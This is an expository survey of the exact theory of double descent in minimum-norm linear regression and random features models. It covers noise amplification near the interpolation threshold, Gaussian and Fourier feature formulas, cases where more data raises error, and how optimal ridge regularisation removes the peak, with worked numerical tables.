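# Double descent in linear regression and random features models: the exact theory

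## Fitting more features than there are data points

In double descent, a model's error on new data typically falls as the model gains adjustable parameters, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Statistics textbooks had long taught the first part of this curve, a U with the best model size near the bottom, and had warned against models that fit their training data perfectly. The second fall drew wide attention after 2018 because large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Four papers in 2019 then reproduced the pattern in linear regression and a closely related model, where the error can be calculated from a formula.

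### Regression with too many unknowns

An analyst has n samples. Each sample consists of p numbers, the features x, and a response y, and the responses follow the rule

y = x·β + ε,

where β is a vector of p true coefficients and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The analyst sees the features and the responses but neither β nor the noise. Stacking the samples gives a matrix X with n rows and p columns. Least squares picks the coefficient vector b that minimises ‖y − Xb‖², the sum of squared errors on the training samples.

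The goal is a small risk rather than a small training error. The risk is the expected squared difference between the prediction x₀·b and the noiseless response x₀·β at a new input x₀. It leaves out the noise in the new response, which adds the same σ² to every predictor's error. If the features are isotropic (uncorrelated and of equal variance) with variance 1, the risk is ‖b − β‖², the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. Always predicting zero then has risk ‖β‖², written r². This is called the null risk, and a fitted model is useful only if its risk is lower.

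With fewer features than samples, there is ordinarily one best coefficient vector b, and its predictions are slightly off for most of the training responses. At p = n, the interpolation threshold, there are as many unknowns as equations, so a single b fits every sample exactly, including the noise, unless the columns happen to be linearly dependent. Beyond the threshold, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit with zero training error. We therefore cannot use training error to choose among them, even though their risks can differ enormously.

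If a single sample has two features, x = (1, 2), and response 5, then every coefficient vector b with b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fits it, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Their sums of squares are 25, 10 and 5. No solution has a sum of squares below 5, so (1, 2) is the minimum-norm solution. It points in the same direction as the sample because any part of b at right angles to the sample would add length without changing the fit.

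Gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks, reaches the minimum-norm exact fit without any added constraint when it starts from b = 0. Each step adds tXᵀ(y − Xb) to b, where t is the step size. Multiplying the errors y − Xb by Xᵀ always gives a weighted sum of the rows of X, which are the training samples. So b stays in the row space of X, the set of all such sums, and the minimum-norm fit is the only exact fit in that space. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) state this as the first proposition of *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, for any t up to one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX.

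In the example that limit is 1/5. With t = 0.1 the path runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), and converges to (1, 2), with each step halving the remaining error. If descent starts instead at (2, −1), which is at right angles to the sample, it ends at (3, 1), which fits equally perfectly but has twice the squared length. Descent never moves the weights in directions at right angles to every sample, so that part of the starting point remains in the solution. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call these directions a "frozen subspace" and conclude that a large model trained on limited data should start from small weights.

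### Signal kept, noise amplified

Write X⁺ for the pseudoinverse of X, the matrix that turns a list of responses into the minimum-norm least-squares coefficients. The estimate is then X⁺y, and putting Xβ + ε in place of y splits it in two:

estimate = X⁺Xβ + X⁺ε.

The first term is the projection of β onto the row space, which is the part of the true coefficients that the samples carry information about. The second is the error that fitting the noise adds to the estimated coefficients.

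Suppose the truth in the example is β = (3, 1). Without noise the response is 5 and the estimate is (1, 2), so the fit has lost (2, −1), at a cost of 5 in squared error. Now let noise of 0.5 push the response up to 5.5. The estimate becomes (1.1, 2.2), and the extra (0.1, 0.2) costs only 0.05. The total is 5.05. The two costs add because the lost signal is perpendicular to the row space while the noise term lies inside it, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, build their calculation on this use of Pythagoras' theorem:

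‖estimate − β‖² = ‖(I − X⁺X)β‖² + ‖X⁺ε‖².

Averaged over the noise, the signal term is the bias and the noise term is the variance. When p ≤ n, the samples ordinarily span every direction, so the bias is zero. When p > n, they span only n of the p directions, so the share of the signal that is lost grows with p. If r² stays fixed, the bias therefore rises with p past the threshold, and any second descent in this set-up must come from the variance.

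How badly the fit amplifies noise depends on the size of the data along each direction. Shrink the sample in the example to a tenth, x = (0.1, 0.2), and the same noise of 0.5 adds (1, 2) to the estimate, at a cost of 5 instead of 0.05. A large matrix works the same way, direction by direction. Its singular values s₁, s₂, … measure how strongly X stretches coefficient vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the pseudoinverse divides by them. For isotropic features the expected noise term is

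σ² (1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …),

with p terms below the threshold and n terms beyond it. One singular value near zero is enough to ruin the sum.

### Why the peak sits at p = n

Adding a feature adds a column to X. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) uses a standard matrix theorem to show that below the threshold a new column cannot raise the smallest singular value, and from the threshold on it cannot lower it.

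Below the threshold, the smallest singular value is the least length that Xb can have when b has length 1. A new column enlarges the set of candidates for b, so this minimum can only fall or stay the same. Past the threshold, the smallest singular value is the least length of Xᵀu over vectors u of length 1 with one entry per sample. A new column adds an entry to Xᵀu, so this minimum can only rise or stay the same. The smallest singular value is therefore never lower than it is at p = n. Past the threshold, the other singular values also rise or stay the same with each added feature, while their number stays at n, so the noise term shrinks or stays the same.

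The smallest singular value need not come near zero, however. McKelvey orders wave-shaped features so that the first n columns are mutually perpendicular and equally long. All singular values are then equal up to the threshold, so fitting doesn't require dividing by a small one. The number of features determines where a peak can occur, but its size depends on which features are used.

Random features do produce a severe one. Advani and Saxe use the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory for the distribution of the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which are the squared singular values of X. Under this law, when the features are independent with variance 1 and n and p are large, the nonzero singular values lie between |√n − √p| and √n + √p. With 100 samples, the lower edge changes as follows:

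| Features p | Lower edge of the singular values | Noise multiplier 1/s² at that edge |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 81 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | unbounded |
| 121 | 1 | 1 |
| 225 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.01 |

In a real sample with p = n, the smallest singular value is very small rather than exactly zero, but it harms the fit in much the same way.

The length of the solution gives a second way to see the descent. For the sample (1, 2) with response 5, the minimum-norm fit has squared length 5. Adding a third feature with value 2 reduces this to 25/9, or about 2.8, because the fit is spread over three coefficients instead of two. Hastie and colleagues offer this shrinkage as the intuition for why variance falls as p grows, since extra columns act like stronger regularisation. The shrinkage also discards signal, so a shorter solution is not necessarily better.

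Actual regularisation acts directly on the small singular values. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on the squared length of b, which replaces the factor 1/s with s/(s² + λ), and this stays finite as s goes to zero. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect because gradient descent learns the directions with small singular values most slowly. Advani and Saxe found that with a signal-to-noise ratio r²/σ² of 5, stopping at the best time gave an error within 3 percent of that from the best ridge penalty.

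A recent test far from machine learning fits this account well. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) used 100 basic patterns to reconstruct maps of sea surface temperature at 44,219 grid points from a small number of sensors. The sensors correspond to samples, and the strengths of the patterns are the coefficients to fit. Across sixteen combinations of design choices, the error could spike near 100 sensors when the fit was unregularised and the readings contained something the 100 patterns could not represent, either measurement noise or finer temperature variation. Regularisation removed the spike entirely. When the readings contained neither noise nor finer variation, there was also no spike with 100 or more sensors, and the fit recovered the maps perfectly.

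### The curve before and after it had a name

Statisticians understood the left side of the peak first. Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, calculated the number of regressors that minimises prediction error and found that it is a small fraction of the number of data points. They considered only p ≤ n.

Physicists studying simple learning machines went past the threshold a few years later. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a letter to PNAS, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) trace the first experiment to Vallet and colleagues in 1989, who trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data and plotted the error against the number of samples. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings with very many features, that the error falls as soon as the ratio of samples to features moves away from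 1. Duin published similar curves for real data in 2000, but plotted the error against the number of features. Loog and colleagues also note that some other methods, including the linear support vector machine, showed no peak in the same studies. In 2017 Advani and Saxe studied how the error changes during training, and saw in simulations that nonlinear networks also overfit worst when their size roughly matched the number of samples.

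Belkin, Hsu and colleagues introduced the name "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They combined the textbook U-shaped error curve and the good performance of very large models into one curve, and showed that curve for two-layer neural networks, random forests and regression on random features. In one experiment with 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the model with 10,000 random features had no predictive ability as a classifier, while much larger models beat the best small one. They suggested that the pattern had gone unnoticed because classical statistics worked with small, fixed sets of features and because regularisation hides the peak. The letter by Loog and colleagues replied to the claim that the pattern had gone unnoticed.

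The term "double descent" describes the shape of the risk curve but doesn't specify where its lowest point lies. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that it does not mean larger models always generalise better. In the simplest linear model, there is no first descent, and the risk rises from the start until the interpolation threshold.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that double descent is not specific to deep learning, and shows the same curve for an image-recognition network and a linear model. Wilson's general explanation is a "soft inductive bias", which combines a model flexible enough to fit anything with a preference for simple solutions among those that fit. In linear regression, the preference is for the solution with the minimum norm, and the explanation is hard to dispute. For deep networks, it relies on a looser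 argument that solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights make up a growing share of the possible solutions as the network grows. Wilson does count representation learning, meaning the learning of useful features, among the things that set deep networks apart.

Practitioners may also never see the peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that ordinary regularisation removes it and that studies of how language models improve with scale generally do not find it. They still consider double descent useful for testing broader theories. The 2018 paper contains one reason the peak can be absent in practice. Fitting about a million images in a thousand classes exactly may take a billion parameters, more than many image networks of the time had.

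### Exact formulas, and their link to networks

Much of learning theory proves upper bounds, which say that the error is at most some quantity. A bound can be far above the actual error, so a bound that rises and falls does not show that the error does too. The 2019 results are exact, meaning they give the error itself. Belkin, Hsu and Xu give an equation for the average error at every finite n and p when the features are Gaussian. Hastie and colleagues allow much more general features, but most of their simple formulas hold only in a limit.

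The exact theory uses the proportional limit, in which the number of data points n and the number of features p both go to infinity while their ratio γ = p/n stays fixed. Classical theory holds p fixed as n grows, so γ goes to zero, far from the threshold at γ = 1. In the proportional limit, γ can be below or above 1, and the random variation between training sets averages out, so the risk converges to a definite number. The limit can be close even at modest sample sizes. Hastie and colleagues plot simulations with only 200 samples alongside their limiting curves.

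Why expect linear regression to bear on neural networks in the first place? A network computes some function f(z; θ) of an input z and its weights θ. If it is very wide, and its weights start at random values θ₀ on a suitable scale, training can fit the data while barely moving any of them. Call the small change β. Then, to a good approximation,

f(z; θ₀ + β) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + ∇f(z; θ₀)·β,

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. If the network's output starts near zero, what remains is a linear regression with one feature per weight. For a single unit that computes a·tanh(wz), the two features are tanh(w₀z) and a₀z(1 − tanh²(w₀z)). Both are curved functions of the input, but the starting weights settle them once and for all, and training only chooses their coefficients. Since β starts at zero, gradient descent on this linear model leads to the minimum-norm fit.

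Researchers call this regime "lazy training", and by 2019 several groups had proved that it occurs under suitable conditions. Hastie and colleagues analyze features that are fixed in advance. They expect that interpolating models could behave significantly differently outside the lazy regime, where a network changes its features as it learns.

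## Gaussian features: the error as the model or the sample grows

When the features are independent standard Gaussians, the average lost signal and the average amplified noise can be calculated exactly for every n and p. Belkin and colleagues do this for a misspecified model, in which the response depends on D variables but the regression uses only p of them. The analyst fits those p coefficients by minimum-norm least squares and sets the other D − p to zero.

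### The formula at finite size

Let A be the sum of squared true coefficients on the chosen variables and B the same sum over the omitted ones, so that A + B = r². Leaving variables out increases the risk in two ways. Their contribution is missing from the predictions, which adds B to the risk. Their contribution to each training response also disturbs the fit. It is a Gaussian random number with variance B, independent of the chosen features, so it acts as extra noise in least squares and makes the effective noise variance B + σ².

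Suppose first that p > n. The fit keeps only the part of the signal that lies in the row space, an n-dimensional subspace of p dimensions. Gaussian samples are equally likely to point in any direction, so all orientations of this subspace are equally likely. If we project p perpendicular unit vectors onto it, the squared lengths of the projections always sum to n, so each averages n/p. On average, the fit therefore keeps a fraction n/p of A and loses A(1 − n/p).

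The noise term depends on the average of 1/s₁² + … + 1/sₙ², which is the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each diagonal entry of this matrix corresponds to one sample and equals one over the squared length of that sample's component perpendicular to the other n − 1 samples. This component lies in a space of p − n + 1 dimensions, so its squared length is a sum of p − n + 1 squared independent standard Gaussians. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has mean 1/(k − 2) when k > 2. Setting k = p − n + 1, each of the n diagonal entries has mean 1/(p − n − 1), so the trace has mean n/(p − n − 1).

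Below the threshold the fit loses none of A, and the same argument applied to the columns of X gives p/(n − p − 1). This half is Breiman and Freedman's result. Altogether:

- for p ≤ n − 2, risk = B + (B + σ²) · p/(n − p − 1)
- for p ≥ n + 2, risk = B + A(1 − n/p) + (B + σ²) · n/(p − n − 1)

At the three sizes in between, the average risk is infinite, although any one data set still has a finite risk. When p = n, the perpendicular part of each sample has a single dimension, and it is close to zero often enough to make the mean of the reciprocal infinite. Belkin and colleagues also prove that, away from the threshold, the error on a single large data set is close to the average with high probability.

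### Adding variables at random

Their main example has D = 100 variables, n = 40 samples, r² = 1 and σ² = 1/25. The analyst chooses the p variables at random, so on average A is p/D and B is 1 − p/D.

| Variables used, p | Signal omitted or lost | Amplified noise | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.68 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 25.08 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 0.60 | 24.80 | 25.4 |
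| 60 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

There is no first descent here. Below the threshold, the best model has no variables, because each added variable explains only a hundredth of the signal while moving the model closer to the threshold. By the formula, the risk rises from the start whenever D(1 + σ²/r²) > n − 1, which is always true if there are at least as many relevant variables as samples.

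Past the threshold, the signal column stops changing. The chosen variables carry a share p/D of the signal and the fit keeps n/p of that, so it keeps n/D of the signal for every p. The second descent therefore comes entirely from a fall in amplified noise, which happens because the multiplier n/(p − n − 1) shrinks and fewer omitted variables are left to act as noise. During this descent, the model needs 73 variables to beat always predicting zero. Using all D variables gives the lowest error of any p if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds D/(D − n − 1), which is about 1.7 here, and the actual ratio is 25.

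### Adding the most important variables first

Belkin and colleagues also consider "prescient" selection, in which the analyst knows which variables matter. They keep the same D, n and noise but let β_j² be proportional to 1/j² and add the variables from largest to smallest β_j². The risk falls from 1 to its minimum of about 0.08 at p = 14, in the classical regime, then climbs to the peak. Past the threshold it falls again, to about 0.40 near p = 53, then rises to 0.63 at p = 100, because the late variables carry almost no signal and still reduce the share of the signal that the fit retains.

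They conclude from this that a small model can be best when researchers choose variables based on their understanding of the phenomenon, as in much of science. In image or speech recognition, the features are plentiful and individually weak, so nobody can rank them in advance, and using all of them can work better.

Werner (2026) tested some of these predictions in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* by fitting models with up to 5,000 features to 50 simulated samples. Only 20 features affected the response, and models with fewer than 20 features used a random selection of those 20. With D = 20 and n = 50, the condition above implies that the first descent should vanish when the signal-to-noise ratio is below about 0.7. In the simulations, the error had a minimum at 20 features when the ratio was 2 or 5, and rose all the way to p = n when the ratio was 0.1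 or 0.5.

Werner then added 100 to between a tenth and a half of the training responses. The first descent disappeared at every signal-to-noise ratio, as expected when the corrupted responses act like noise with a very large variance. With 5,000 features, however, Werner found the minimum-norm fit surprisingly robust. Its error was comparable to that of the fit on clean data, and it outperformed several methods designed to resist outliers.

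The exact formula suggests a less favorable explanation. With 50 samples and 5,000 features, the fit keeps only 1 percent of the signal, so its predictions are close to zero whether or not the data are clean. Five corrupted responses still add about 10 to the risk, and 25 add about 50. With Gaussian coefficients, the null risk (the risk of always predicting zero) is only about 20, so the formula implies that the contaminated fit does worse than always predicting zero. The study did not include ridge regression, the obvious competitor.

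### Waves instead of Gaussian variables

The peak needs neither Gaussian features nor noise in the responses. In the second model of Belkin and colleagues, a signal on a grid of D points is a sum of D waves, with random coefficients whose squares sum to 1 on average. Each grid point enters the sample with probability n/D, and each wave enters the regression with probability p/D. There is no noise, but the omitted waves do the same damage. As D, n and p grow in proportion, the risk for p > n tends to

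1 − 2n/D + n(1 − n/D)/(p − n).

This equals the limit of the Gaussian formula for randomly chosen variables with σ² = 0. The 2020 paper prints the last term with an extra factor p/D, apparently by mistake, since a direct calculation with one observed point gives the formula without it. If the sample covers a quarter of the grid, the risk is 1.25 with half the waves and 0.75 with all of them.

Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, add noise and the missing case p < n. They also repair a gap in the original proof, which assumed that any choice of rows and columns of the Fourier matrix gives a matrix of full rank. That assumption fails on a grid of four points, where two different waves can take the same values at two of the points. The lost rank is a vanishing fraction of the total as the grid grows, so the limit still holds.

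Below the threshold, the noise-free limit is 1 − 2p/D + p(1 − p/D)/(n − p), which is lower than the Gaussian limit. The waves are exactly perpendicular on the full grid, so the omitted waves interfere less with the fitted ones if the sample covers most of the grid. Randomly chosen waves can therefore produce a first descent when n exceeds D/2. With n = 0.8D, the risk falls from 1 to 0.8 at p = 0.4D, diverges at p = n, and then falls to 0.2 when every wave is included.

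Xu and colleagues say that, with noise, whether a small or large model does better depends on both the noise level and the sampling ratio. Comparing the two models' minimum errors gives a simpler rule. It is best to use all the waves if the total noise across the grid is smaller than the total signal, and none if it is larger.

### More data can hurt

So far the sample has stayed fixed while the model grew. We can also fix the model and collect more data. Suppose the regression includes every relevant variable, so that B = 0. In the proportional limit the exact formula then becomes

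- for γ < 1, risk = σ²γ/(1 − γ)
- for γ > 1, risk = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

Adding samples lowers γ = p/n, so a model that starts with more features than samples must pass through the peak at γ = 1 before it has more samples than features. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, isolates this effect with p = 1,000 features, r = 1 and σ = 0.1. The risk is 0.51 at 500 samples and reaches a minimum of 0.19 at n = p(1 − σ/r) = 900. It then rises to about 1.0 at 990 samples, which is no better than predicting zero, and diverges at 1,000. It returns to 0.19 at about 1,053 samples.

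Each new sample reveals one more direction of β, which reduces the error by r²/p = 0.001 on average. It also increases the error from amplified noise by roughly σ²p/(p − n)², which is 0.00004 at 500 samples, 0.001 at 900 and 0.1 at 990. The minimum therefore falls near 900 samples, where the increase begins to exceed the reduction.

An extra sample can amplify noise if it adds only a small component in a new direction. Nakkiran gives an example that works as follows if every sample has its typical length, √1000 or about 32. Suppose 999 samples point along 999 of the 1000 coordinate axes. All the singular values are then about 32, and the fit is very stable. The next sample is a Gaussian vector of about the same length, but it lies almost entirely in directions the old samples already cover. Only one coordinate, typically of size 1, is new. Subtracting suitable multiples of the old samples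 from the new one leaves only this coordinate, and the smallest singular value drops from 32 to about 0.7 or less. The fit must now estimate β in the new direction from this coordinate alone, dividing any noise in the response by that small number.

The general rule is exact. A new sample x raises the sum of the 1/s² by

(1 + the squared length of the weights that reproduce the covered part of x from the old samples) / (the squared length of the uncovered part of x).

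The uncovered part has an average squared length of p − n, so the increase is small when features far outnumber samples and grows sharply near the threshold.

These results concern averages and limits, and a single pair of training sets might behave differently. Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, work out how much the risk fluctuates around its limit. With 100 features, they find pairs of sample sizes below 100 for which the larger sample has the higher risk and the 95 percent intervals do not overlap, so the harm is large enough to show up in typical data sets of modest size.

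### The best ridge penalty removes the peak

All of this concerns regression without a penalty. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, ask what happens if the analyst uses ridge regression with the best possible λ. With isotropic Gaussian features, each direction of the data carries r²/p of the signal on average. In a direction with singular value s, ridge regression has expected squared error

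(λ²r²/p + σ²s²)/(s² + λ)².

The λ² term is signal lost to shrinkage and the σ² term is noise. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = pσ²/r². Since s has dropped out, one penalty is best for every direction at once, and for every sample size. Many papers average the squared errors over the samples instead of summing them, which divides the penalty by n and gives

λ* = σ²γ/r²,

or γ divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, credit this formula to Dobriban and Wager in 2018, who showed that it also holds for correlated features if the true coefficients are random and favour no direction.

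With the best penalty, the error in each direction simplifies to σ²/(s² + pσ²/r²), which stays finite at s = 0 and falls as s grows. If we count missing singular values as zeros, adding a sample can't lower any of the p values, so it can't raise the risk. In the example above, the new sample turned a zero into 0.7. This increases the error only for the unpenalised fit, which leaves out the zeros and divides by every other singular value.

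In the proportional limit the best ridge risk is

½ [t + √(t² + 4r²σ²)], with t = r²(1 − 1/γ) − σ².

This rises steadily with γ and has no peak. For the model with 1,000 features it compares with the minimum-norm fit as follows:

| Samples n | Minimum-norm risk | Best ridge risk |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.155 |
| 990 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | unbounded | 0.095 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.059 |

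The penalty barely changes the error at 500 samples but greatly reduces it near 1,000. The peak is therefore a property of the unpenalised fit, and the data near the threshold are still usable.

The same holds as the model grows. Nakkiran and colleagues project the inputs onto a random subspace, which is nearly the same as choosing variables at random. They prove that with the best penalty, a larger subspace never has a higher expected risk. In the example with 100 variables and 40 samples, the limiting formula gives a best ridge risk of roughly 0.94 with 20 variables, 0.88 with 40 and 0.62 with 100. Their theorems hold at every finite size and for every fixed β. They also prove that the risk keeps falling with more data under any fixed penalty larger than the best one, so using too much regularisation still avoids the peak.

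The analyst doesn't know r² or σ², so has to estimate the penalty. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) proposes an iterative method for this. In its simulations, the method came close to the best possible error at moderate to high noise and did better than plugging estimates into the signal-to-noise formula.

### What is known for correlated features

The proof relies on the same penalty being best in every direction, but the best penalties can differ greatly. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a case with two features in which 98 percent of samples contain only the first feature, with response exactly 1, and the rest contain only the second, with response +20 or −20 at random. The best penalty is much larger for the noisy second feature than for the first, but ridge regression applies a single λ to both. Even with the best λ for each sample size, the risk rises from below 0.157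 with one sample to above 0.179 with two. The example depends on noise that differs between features, and its features are far from Gaussian.

For correlated Gaussian features and noise with constant variance, they conjecture that the best ridge penalty does make the risk fall with every added sample. They checked a sufficient condition for this numerically in various cases. In one experiment with 30 features, half of them with ten times the variance of the others, the unpenalised risk peaked near 15 and 30 samples, while the risk under the best ridge penalty had no peaks. They proved the result only for a modified penalty that accounts for the features' covariance.

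Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, settled the question in the proportional limit. They show that ridge regression is equivalent in this limit to averaging minimum-norm fits over many random subsamples of the data, with a smaller subsample corresponding to a larger penalty. The average with the best subsample size provably doesn't get worse as data accumulate, so neither does the best ridge fit. Their theorem covers general covariances and nonlinear responses, as long as the strength of the linear signal relative to the rest of the response stays fixed. It does not prove the conjecture as stated, which covers every finite n and p.

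Patil and colleagues extended the limiting result to test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. They also proved a partial converse, that the risk can rise with more data when the penalty is badly chosen. Their analysis allows negative penalties, because the best λ can be below zero when the features are correlated and outnumber the samples.

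## Missing, correlated and latent features

Large neural networks often predict best with far more parameters than samples. Regression on isotropic features never does if it includes every relevant variable. Hastie and colleagues start from that case and then change the features until the lowest risk occurs with more parameters than samples.

### Where the isotropic curve is lowest

Hastie and colleagues prove that the limiting risk past the threshold, r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1), does not depend on the features being Gaussian. Independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and slightly more than four finite moments are enough. In terms of γ, the local minimum that Nakkiran found at n = p(1 − σ/r) is at

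γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1),

which lies past the threshold only if the SNR exceeds 1. If the SNR is 1 or less, the risk falls throughout γ > 1 but never gets below the null risk.

With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the risk falls below the null risk of 5 once γ exceeds 1.25, and it has a local minimum of 3.47 at γ = 1.81. The overall minimum is still below the interpolation threshold. It is zero, at γ = 0, because the whole signal is then in a few coefficients that can be estimated almost perfectly from a large sample.

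That comparison is a little artificial. Because r² stays fixed, each value of γ corresponds to a different true model, with the same signal spread over more coefficients as γ grows. An analyst who adds variables is instead working with one fixed true model and gradually including more of its variables.

### Leaving part of the signal out

Suppose the observed features carry a share κ of the signal r², and variables that the analyst never sees carry the rest. If all these variables are independent with variance 1, the limiting risk is

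- for γ < 1, (1 − κ)r² + [(1 − κ)r² + σ²] · γ/(1 − γ)
- for γ > 1, (1 − κ)r² + κr²(1 − 1/γ) + [(1 − κ)r² + σ²] · 1/(γ − 1)

This is the limit of the finite-size formula of Belkin, Hsu and Xu. Its parts are the unseen signal, the observed signal that the fit loses, and the noise in the bracket, which comes from both the unseen signal and σ². The limit does not depend on the number of unseen variables, which can be infinite.

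The shape of the curve depends on how quickly κ grows with the model. Hastie and colleagues let the unseen share fall as (1 + γ)^(−a), so that a large a means the early features capture most of the signal. For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, their formula gives these minima:

| a | Lowest risk below the threshold | Lowest risk past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00, with no features | 4.62, near γ = 5.3 |
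| 2 | 4.59, near γ = 0.2 | 4.09, near γ = 2.75 |
| 5 | 2.22, near γ = 0.4 | 3.52, near γ = 1.9 |

So the overall minimum can move past the threshold, but with a = 1 the gain over always predicting zero is less than 8 percent. When the early features capture the signal quickly, a small model is best again.

Hastie and colleagues explain that adding features to a misspecified model can reduce bias as well as variance. In this example, as with randomly chosen variables, only the variance falls. The unseen signal and the lost signal add up to r²(1 − κ/γ), which increases with γ because each new feature captures less signal than the one before, so κ/γ shrinks.

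Tuning a ridge penalty changes which model size is best. With a = 2, the lowest ridge risk is about 3.24 and occurs near γ = 1, where the minimum-norm risk diverges. Larger models do worse even with the best penalty. This is consistent with the theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues that extra features never increase the risk under the best penalty, because their features are random projections that all carry the same signal on average, whereas the late features here carry very little. *Data coarse graining can improve model performance* presents a related solvable ridge model, in which averaging out weakly relevant features can improve predictions even though it can only remove information about the response.

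### Two spectra decide the risk

Correlated features can be rotated into uncorrelated ones with unequal variances s₁, …, s_p, the eigenvalues of the feature covariance. This rotation changes neither the minimum-norm predictions nor the risk. Below the threshold, the variances don't affect the risk, so the isotropic formula holds for any invertible covariance. *When predict can also explain* applies this result to models of neural activity in which one hidden variable is useful and the other p − 1 are pure noise. With fewer variables than samples, the risk depends on the number of noise variables but not on their variances.

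Past the threshold, the risk depends on two distributions. H is the plain distribution of the eigenvalues. G weights each eigenvalue by the share of r² that β has along its direction, so it records whether the signal lies in high-variance or low-variance directions. The formulas use a number c₀ that solves

1 − 1/γ = H-average of 1/(1 + c₀γs).

Define

Q = c₀γ · [H-average of s²/(1 + c₀γs)²] / [H-average of s/(1 + c₀γs)²].

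Then

- variance = σ²Q
- bias = r²(1 + Q) · G-average of s/(1 + c₀γs)²

If every s is 1, then c₀ = 1/(γ(γ − 1)) and Q = 1/(γ − 1), which recovers the isotropic formula. The paper mistakenly omits the factor c₀ from the variance and prints the isotropic c₀ as its reciprocal, γ(γ − 1).

Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, use a form that is easier to read. Set τ = 1/(c₀γ). The equation for c₀ becomes

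s₁/(s₁ + τ) + … + s_p/(s_p + τ) = n.

On average, the fit keeps about a fraction s/(s + τ) of the coefficient in a direction with variance s, where τ is the value that makes these fractions add up to the number of samples, n. A ridge penalty τ would cause the same shrinkage if the analyst knew the covariance exactly. If D is the sum of the squared fractions, then Q = D/(n − D).

For example, take 100 samples and 360 features, 40 with variance 9 and 320 with variance 0.25. Then τ = 1, since 40 × 0.9 + 320 × 0.2 = 100. The bias depends heavily on where the signal lies:

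| Location of the signal | Bias as a share of the null risk |
|---|---|
| The 40 high-variance directions | 0.02 |
| Equal coefficients in all 360 directions | 0.23 |
| The 320 low-variance directions | 1.17 |
| For comparison, isotropic features with the same n and p | 0.72 |

If the signal lies in the low-variance directions, the fit is worse than always predicting zero, even without noise, because the signal it misses distorts the coefficients it learns. The variance of the fit is 0.82σ², against 0.38σ² for isotropic features, so unequal feature variances help only when the signal lies in the high-variance directions.

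Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, show that the minimum-norm estimate behaves like a ridge estimate in distribution as well as in average error. The ridge estimate comes from a simpler problem and has the same τ as its penalty. They also prove that choosing the ridge penalty by cross-validation, which measures prediction error on held-out samples, nearly minimises both the prediction error and the coefficient error for most β.

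Hastie and colleagues proved for isotropic features that the penalty chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation performs as well as the best penalty in the limit. They also gave a shortcut for computing the leave-one-out errors of the minimum-norm fit, whose training errors are all zero and so carry no information. The leave-one-out error on sample i is entry i of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. For the single sample (1, 2) with response 5, XXᵀ = 5, so the error is 1/(1/5) = 5. This is correct because a fit to no data predicts zero.

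### Noisy readings of a few hidden variables

In the latent-space model, each sample has d hidden variables z, independent with variance 1, and the response is θ·z plus noise of variance σ_ξ². The analyst sees p features instead, and each is a noisy reading of the hidden variables:

x_j = w_j·z + u_j,

where w_j has length 1 and u_j is independent noise with variance 1. If the w_j cover the hidden directions evenly, the feature covariance has d eigenvalues equal to 1 + p/d and p − d equal to 1, with d/p between 0 and 1. The coefficients β lie entirely in the d high-variance directions, which is the favourable case in the table above.

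Adding features also makes the hidden variables easier to read. With p features, even the best linear predictor misses ‖θ‖²/(1 + p/d) of the signal. Hastie and colleagues plot cases with 20 hidden variables. For 400 samples, ‖θ‖ = 1 and no response noise, the formulas give:

| Features p | γ | Error from fitting | Signal the features cannot reveal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.25 | 0.156 | 0.038 | 0.195 |
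| 800 | 2 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.051 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.0050 | 0.0099 | 0.015 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 0.0031 | 0.0050 | 0.0081 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 0.0026 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 |

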